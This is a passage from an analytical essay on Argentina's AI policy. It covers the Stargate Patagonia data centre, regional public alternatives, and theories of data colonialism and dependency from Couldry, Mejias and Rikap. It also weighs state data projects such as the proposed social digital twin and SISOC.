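The government's supporters can reply that Argentina already depends on foreign AI. OpenAI wrote that millions of Argentines use ChatGPT every week, and none of them needs a data centre in Patagonia for that. If the country turned the project away, it would keep buying the same service from abroad and sell nothing in return. This argument is strong because people who accept it need only believe that exporting electricity in the form of compute is better than not exporting it, not that hosting a server brings sovereignty.

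*Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial*, a January 2026 paper by Argentina's Foreign Ministry (Cancillería argentina), makes the fullest official case for Argentina as an AI hub. It compares AI with electricity, which not only replaced steam engines but also let factory owners rearrange whole buildings and invent new ways of producing things. The paper argues that AI similarly makes prediction cheap, and that almost every industry that learns to use it should gain. On this view, a country can benefit enormously without owning the best model, just as it can benefit from electricity without manufacturing turbines.

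The ministry then lists Argentina's strengths as skilled workers, solid education and science, lively technology companies, digital infrastructure, and an energy supply that it can expand. It cites the investment company BlackRock, which divides the development of AI into three phases: construction, adoption, and transformation of the economy. The first phase is under way, according to the paper, and benefits chipmakers, cloud providers, property companies, and suppliers of energy and materials, among others. Argentina could plausibly be one of these suppliers.

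Little of the rest is open to Argentina, since the same paper reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 73 per cent of the global generative AI market in 2024. Argentina's skilled workers are also a weaker advantage than they seem, because by Milei's account they already work from home for foreign employers. The data centre would need few of them. Kargieman expected thousands of jobs during construction and about 100 afterwards, mostly in maintenance, and said direct employment was no reason to build it.

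The value of hosting data centres depends largely on the terms Argentina can negotiate. AgendAR argues that compute is scarce everywhere, so investors want places to build, but the countries that attract them offer steady power, a grid connection, quick permits and long contracts with an identifiable partner. Patagonia's wind is strong but not steady, and Stargate's main partner still hasn't been named. Investors who can choose among several countries will not easily agree to pay higher taxes or reserve a share of compute for local universities.

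Researchers at Fundar, an Argentine policy institute, find that inconsistent domestic policy holds the country back. This is a problem for both Milei and Magnani, because neither a foreign investor nor a public programmer can plan ten years ahead if each government undoes the last one's work. The school laptop programme, for example, changed direction three times in a decade. RIGI addresses the problem for investors by binding future governments for 30 years, but nobody has offered public programmers a similar guarantee.

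### Public and regional alternatives

Argentina already owns some of the infrastructure a public alternative would need. The state company ARSAT runs the satellites and fibre network that Magnani wrote about in 2014, and it has a data centre at Benavídez, outside Buenos Aires. Milei's first reform bill listed the company for privatisation, but the version that Congress passed in 2024 left it out. ARSAT can keep a ministry's records on servers subject to Argentine law, but training a large model would be harder. In Cenital's panel discussion *Inteligencia Artificial, carrera geopolítica y soberanía* (2026), Nicolás Wolovick, who directs the supercomputing centre at the National University of Córdoba, stressed the extreme concentration of computing power and said that nobody had ever needed as many calculations as now. A sovereign AI bill is also before Congress, but even if it passed, the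 state would have to import the processors, because nobody in Latin America makes them.

The closest match to the regional action Magnani called for in 2021 is Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence launched on 10 February 2026. The centre is a private corporation with public funding, and universities, libraries and government bodies from several countries, including Argentina, support the project. It aims to give the region its own model and to reduce the biases found in American ones. The first version cost about 550,000 dollars, while the sum announced for Stargate Argentina is roughly 45,000 times as much. That budget was too small to build a model from scratch, so the developers adapted Llama, which Meta lets others download and modify, and trained it on Amazon's cloud.

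Brazil, which has much more money, presented an AI plan in July 2024 worth 23 billion reais (about 4 billion dollars) over four years. The plan included models trained on Brazilian data and a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. A public computer of that size would give Brazilian researchers the right to decide what runs on it, which Stargate does not offer Argentine researchers. Brazil would still have to import the chips and, when they wear out, their replacements.

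Magnani's old argument for free software partly applies to these projects. If Meta stopped publishing its models, the Chilean team behind Latam-GPT could keep and improve the one it has, much as a province can legally take over Huayra. But to train a successor to Llama, the team would need thousands of advanced chips, which a licence to modify the old model doesn't provide, whereas a programmer can maintain an operating system on an ordinary laptop.

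## Comparison with theories of data colonialism and digital dependency

Magnani explains why Latin America stays dependent in scattered essays and interviews, using terms that other writers have developed into theories. In the 2020 essay on platforms, he writes of colonising "nuestra vida analógica" ("our analogue life"), meaning daily life rather than territory. This idea is close to the theory of data colonialism. In the 2021 interview, he describes companies in the central countries exerting power over the rest of the world, which is close to Latin American dependency theory.

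Nothing in either text shows that he took these overlapping ideas from those theories. Zuboff, who compares the technology companies to Spanish conquistadors, is a likelier source for the colonial language.

### Data colonialism

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias proposed in *Data colonialism* (2018) that companies now take human life itself, in the form of data, much as colonial powers took land, minerals and labour. In a 2024 interview with the LSE Review of Books, they describe what is taken as "the daily flow of our lives". In their account, a person adds to a company's stock of data even while resting or chatting with relatives, whereas Marxists usually look for exploitation at work.

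Couldry and Mejias say that companies justify taking data with an old colonial argument. Data, like nature and labour before it, is supposedly cheap, plentiful and without a real owner. It also supposedly needs refining with advanced technology that only the companies have, so everyone else's part is to produce it and hand it over. A company can then sell the data, use it to influence what people buy, or simply accumulate it, because investors will pay more for a company that holds a lot.

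Couldry and Mejias (2022) call the seizure of data colonial rather than just capitalist because, they argue, capitalism itself grew out of colonialism, through which European powers gathered the resources that drove industrial growth. On this view, the seizure of data may be laying the ground for an economic order that nobody can yet describe, as colonial silver and sugar did before the factory. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they add that the drive to acquire "territory" persists, though the scale and intensity of dispossession have changed.

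The history is plausible, but capitalism may have colonial origins without every new way of making money being colonial. David Harvey, a British geographer, offers a less demanding description with "accumulation by dispossession", his term for profit made by taking over what was common, public or unpaid. Marx had described how English landlords fenced off common land before industrial capitalism began. Harvey argued in *The New Imperialism* (2003) that such taking never stopped, and counted the privatisation of public services as a modern case.

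Magnani relies on Harvey's idea in his review of Zuboff, and it suits platforms fairly well, though not perfectly. Villagers lost the use of a fenced field, while someone who uploads a photograph still has it. The user does lose control over the copy and any share in the profit from it.

### From dependency theory to Rikap

Dependency theory began with a question about trade. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued in 1949 that the prices of raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, so the countries of the "periphery" must export more and more to buy the same amount of manufactured goods from the "centre". Twenty years later, the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto added that dependence lasts because some groups within the periphery, such as exporters and the partners of foreign firms, benefit from it. Ruy Mauro Marini, a Brazilian Marxist,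 argued that local owners recover what they lose in trade by exploiting their workers more intensely. These writers disagreed about how far a dependent country could grow, but they agreed that it was not simply a rich country at an earlier stage.

The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap applies this tradition to AI in her 2026 book on digital dependency. She compares making AI to baking a cake that needs all three of its ingredients, which are algorithms, data and infrastructure. She writes that most machines lose value as they wear out, but an AI model gains value with use because people worldwide improve it without pay. This is a little too simple, since a model improves only if its developer retrains it on what users did. But this supports her argument, because retraining requires the infrastructure that the periphery lacks.

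Rikap also writes that AI models neither reason nor plan and are only very good predictors. This claim looks dated in 2026, but her theory doesn't depend on it, because a country that relies on someone else's AI has more to lose as AI becomes more capable.

Rikap's most original idea is that a company can control knowledge and equipment it does not own. *El Oligopolio Tecnológico Global, la periferia digital y América Latina* (Borrastero and Juncos, 2024) summarises this idea, which she developed with the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall. A leading company, which Rikap and Lundvall call an "intellectual monopoly", organises a network of universities, small technology firms, suppliers, clients and even competitors. Each member contributes some knowledge, and the leader captures much of the income from the combined result. For example, a university might develop a method with a company's researchers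 and publish it for anyone to read. If only the company has the data and computers to turn the method into a product, it can capture most of the income even though the university is named on the paper.

Borrastero and Juncos give an example that poses a problem for Magnani's argument. Kubernetes, a program that automatically runs applications across many servers, is free software. Google wrote it and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and it now works in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and the Chinese company Tencent. Free software of this kind does not weaken the largest companies, because they gain a common standard and still own the servers.

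Latin America's own technology companies are also dependent. Borrastero and Juncos find that Mercado Libre and two Brazilian firms, the retailer Magazine Luiza and the digital bank Nubank, imitate the technology giants on a far smaller scale and depend on them for essential infrastructure. Mercado Libre uses Amazon's cloud, and so does Chile's government. A successful local company therefore pays part of its income to a foreign one, and a state that moves its records to a foreign cloud gives up some of its power to set the terms on which they are held.

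Rikap credits Argentina's good programmers to decades of public support for computing and software, which she calls the country's only lasting industrial policy. Her account is more encouraging for Magnani than the story of the school laptops, because it means Argentina has kept up at least one such policy through many changes of government. But she also argues that these programmers' work does not prepare them to build the most advanced AI.

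In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Rikap and four colleagues call for publicly led alternatives at every level, from data centres to search engines and AI models. Several countries would build them together, because hardly any could afford to do so alone. Magnani devotes a single sentence to a regional community and offers no plan of this kind, though finding the money and keeping a dozen governments in agreement would be as hard for Rikap as for him.

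### Companies against users, or centre against periphery?

All these writers think a few very large companies gain the most. They differ more over what those companies take. For Couldry and Mejias it is daily life, turned into data. For Rikap it is also scientific knowledge and the income from it. Magnani has complained of both at different times. In 2014 he worried about licence fees and lost skills, and by 2020 about data and unpaid posts.

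The deeper disagreement is over who loses. Couldry and Mejias put the main divide between corporations and people everywhere, in China and North America as well as Argentina, although they say the harm falls hardest on those whom colonialism has always harmed. They also admit that some users benefit, such as people who have dinner delivered by badly paid couriers. Rikap and the older dependency theorists put the divide between centres and peripheries. Magnani's remark about central countries fits their view, but his phrase about analogue life fits Couldry and Mejias's, because a teenager in Ohio has an analogue life to colonise as much as one in Rosario does.

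Magnani doesn't seem to notice that a country can become less dependent on foreign technology while its people's data is still extracted. Suppose an Argentine company replaced Google in the country's schools and collected the same data on pupils. A dependency theorist would see some progress, because profits, jobs and skills would stay in Argentina, but Couldry and Mejias would see almost none, because the pupils would be in the same position as before. Magnani's best example, universities that run Moodle on their own servers, counts as progress on both views, and perhaps that is why he never had to choose between them. He would have to choose in the case of Mercado Libre, which was founded in Argentina but also collects its users' data.

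The largest gap in Magnani's account is its treatment of local elites. He says that people need a state that understands what is happening, which implies that governments sign bad agreements out of ignorance. Cardoso and Faletto would reply that some officials and business owners understand the agreements and expect to gain from them. The RIGI investment regime fits their explanation better than his, since Congress debated it at length and its advantages go to local investors as well as foreign ones.

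Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, thinks this local layer is shrinking. He argues in ALAI's *Pax Silica* (2026) that the United States needs fewer intermediaries when it can enforce its terms through licences and access to the only chips that matter. He points to an order that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 to promote exports of complete AI packages, from hardware to applications. That same month, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim of selling chips to China was to get its developers addicted to American technology. Morozov thinks the United States intends to create this dependence.

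Lutnick's remark is unusually direct evidence of intent, though it concerned China, which has the means to build substitutes. Morozov may be right about chips but wrong about data centres, because someone still has to supply the land, electricity and permits. In Patagonia, an Argentine company offered to do so.

Their remedies follow from where they see the divide. Couldry and Mejias expect little from regulation. They point out that the European Union's data protection law depends on consent, which people often give because the market leaves them little choice, and that its newer laws are meant to make data markets fairer rather than smaller. This is a good objection to the hope Magnani places in the Digital Markets Act, since making services work with one another could weaken Google without reducing the number of companies that collect data.

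Couldry and Mejias put more faith in social movements. They cite Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of mostly immigrant food couriers in New York who organised for a minimum wage and better conditions. They also founded the Tierra Común network with the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte. But better-paid couriers still depend on an app that someone else owns. Rikap's public infrastructure would address the problem Magnani describes more directly, though it would be far more expensive.

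### Is "colonialism" the right word?

The term "data colonialism" risks making historical colonialism seem milder than it was. Colonial powers ruled by force and killed and enslaved people on an enormous scale, while technology companies attract users with services such as free email.

Couldry and Mejias reply in the LSE interview that they claim no "one-to-one correspondence". They say that colonialism always varied in its methods and intensity, but its function of extracting and dispossessing has stayed the same. They add that violence has not disappeared, citing workers in the Philippines who watch horrific videos for very low wages so that users elsewhere never see those videos.

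The example is strong and follows old colonial lines, but it concerns workers, and the thesis is about everyone who produces data. Couldry and Mejias say the new order rests on "force, rather than choice", which is hard to believe of someone who posts holiday photographs. It is more plausible for an employee who would lose her job without WhatsApp, though even she is under economic pressure, not military rule. The appeal to function is also too broad, because many systems extract and dispossess without being colonial.

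A related worry is that the theory portrays users as raw material and overlooks what they do for themselves. In *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship* (2019), the Argentine scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord drew attention to Latin American activists who gather and use data for their own purposes. Argentine women's groups, for example, counted murders of women from press reports when the state published no figures. This worry applies less to Couldry and Mejias's recent work. They want people to reclaim their data as "a tool to act on the world", and say that many of the most creative responses come from feminist, anti-racist and indigenous groups.

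The objection does little to weaken Magnani's position. He uses "colonise" as a figure of speech in his essay, and his argument about schools would be just as good without it, because a school that can't leave Google is dependent whether or not anyone has colonised it.

### When the state holds the data

Magnani's position is more open to the objection that states can abuse data too, a problem he encountered with Argentina's biometric system in 2014. Argentina has a newer example. On 22 May 2026 the Ministry of Human Capital, which is responsible for social policy, announced the "Gemelo Digital Social", or social digital twin, in a video. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system, fed with data to simulate the system's behaviour and foresee faults. The ministry proposed to model the population in the same way, combining social, educational, employment and territorial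 data from across the state and using AI to predict the effects of policies. The minister, Sandra Pettovello, said the data would be anonymised and statistical.

The announcement named no legal basis, budget or supplier. The opposition deputy Juan Marino put 55 questions to the government in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de Resolución*, a draft resolution for the lower house of Congress. He asked whether the system could cause anyone to lose a pension or benefit, and whether officials could cross-reference welfare records with data on protests and unions. He also asked whether foreign companies could keep the data or train their own models on it. Another question, which Magnani would have asked in 2014, was whether Congress and the public universities would be able to read the source code.

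A section of the draft concerns Palantir, a US company that analyses data for armies, intelligence services and other clients. Palantir markets part of its software as the "digital twin" of an organisation, and Milei received its co-founder, Peter Thiel, a month before the announcement. These are good reasons to ask about a link, but they aren't evidence of a contract. Palantir's interest in Argentina is also older than Milei's government. According to AIthropology Lab's *Palantir and the Digital Twin That Does Not Yet Exist* (2026), state agencies explored using its tools in 2017 on the archives about the 1994 bombing of the AMIA, a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires.

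So far the twin has only been announced. Celichini (2026), in *Gemelo Social Digital*, reported that two months later people in the ministry admitted "no hay nada" ("there is nothing"). On 28 August, more than thirty people spoke at a lower-house hearing about Thiel and Palantir, but Thiel and the officials the deputies had invited stayed away. Perfil's *El Estado predictor* (2026), an opinion piece, had already called such systems a new form of digital colonisation, a use of the word in which Argentina's own government could be the coloniser.

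The ministry already has a less ambitious system in operation. El Cronista reports that the platform, called SISOC, combines information on the people and community centres that national social programmes reach, and holds 7.2 million individual profiles. The ministry built it with its own resources to replace what one official described as countless spreadsheets, so it largely satisfies Magnani's concern about who controls the technology. But local ownership does not resolve Marino's questions about benefits and protests, which the people in those profiles have as much reason as anyone to ask.

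Marino's two foreign precedents support the same point. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting fraud in child benefits led the authorities to falsely accuse tens of thousands of families, many of them poor and of foreign origin, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Under an automated scheme known as Robodebt, Australia wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Both countries are rich democracies that were using data on their own residents, and dependence on a foreign power caused neither scandal.

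Leaving the data with companies would not protect people from the state, though. Couldry and Mejias observe that governments are often glad to use what companies have collected, as in Magnani's example of PRISM. Citizens can also restrain a state in some ways that they cannot restrain a foreign supplier. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, another Dutch system for flagging suspected fraud, violated human rights.

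In *Artificial intelligences, their policies and regulations and criteria of technological sovereignty* (2026), the Argentine researcher Ariel Vercelli defines technological sovereignty as the power to make free use of humanity's scientific and technological heritage. Its opposite, dependence, means being subject to other people's technology and unable to develop one's own. Individuals, groups, communities and states can all hold this power, and he notes that they rarely agree. When a state runs surveillance systems, its sovereignty may conflict with that of its citizens. By this definition, SISOC could increase the Argentine state's sovereignty while reducing a welfare recipient's. A community network like the one in Quintana would count as sovereign even though no government owns it.

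Vercelli divides AI into eight layers, including hardware, connections, software, data and governance, and suggests questions to ask about each. He warns that an advanced law is of little use to a state that remains dependent in the other layers. He also thinks a country should not wait to become a technological power before acting, a view close to Magnani's description of sovereignty as a way of travelling. He wants public bodies, communities and private firms to develop the technology together.

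Vercelli defines sovereignty too broadly. He counts corporations among the groups that can be sovereign, so Google's freedom to use its technology as it likes is also sovereignty. He gives no rule for deciding whose sovereignty should prevail when two conflict, and a welfare recipient dealing with a ministry needs one. Some of Marino's questions point towards a rule. He asks how a person could find out what the system had inferred about her, correct it, and have a human review a decision based on it. Those rights would be worth having against a ministry or a company, wherever the server was.
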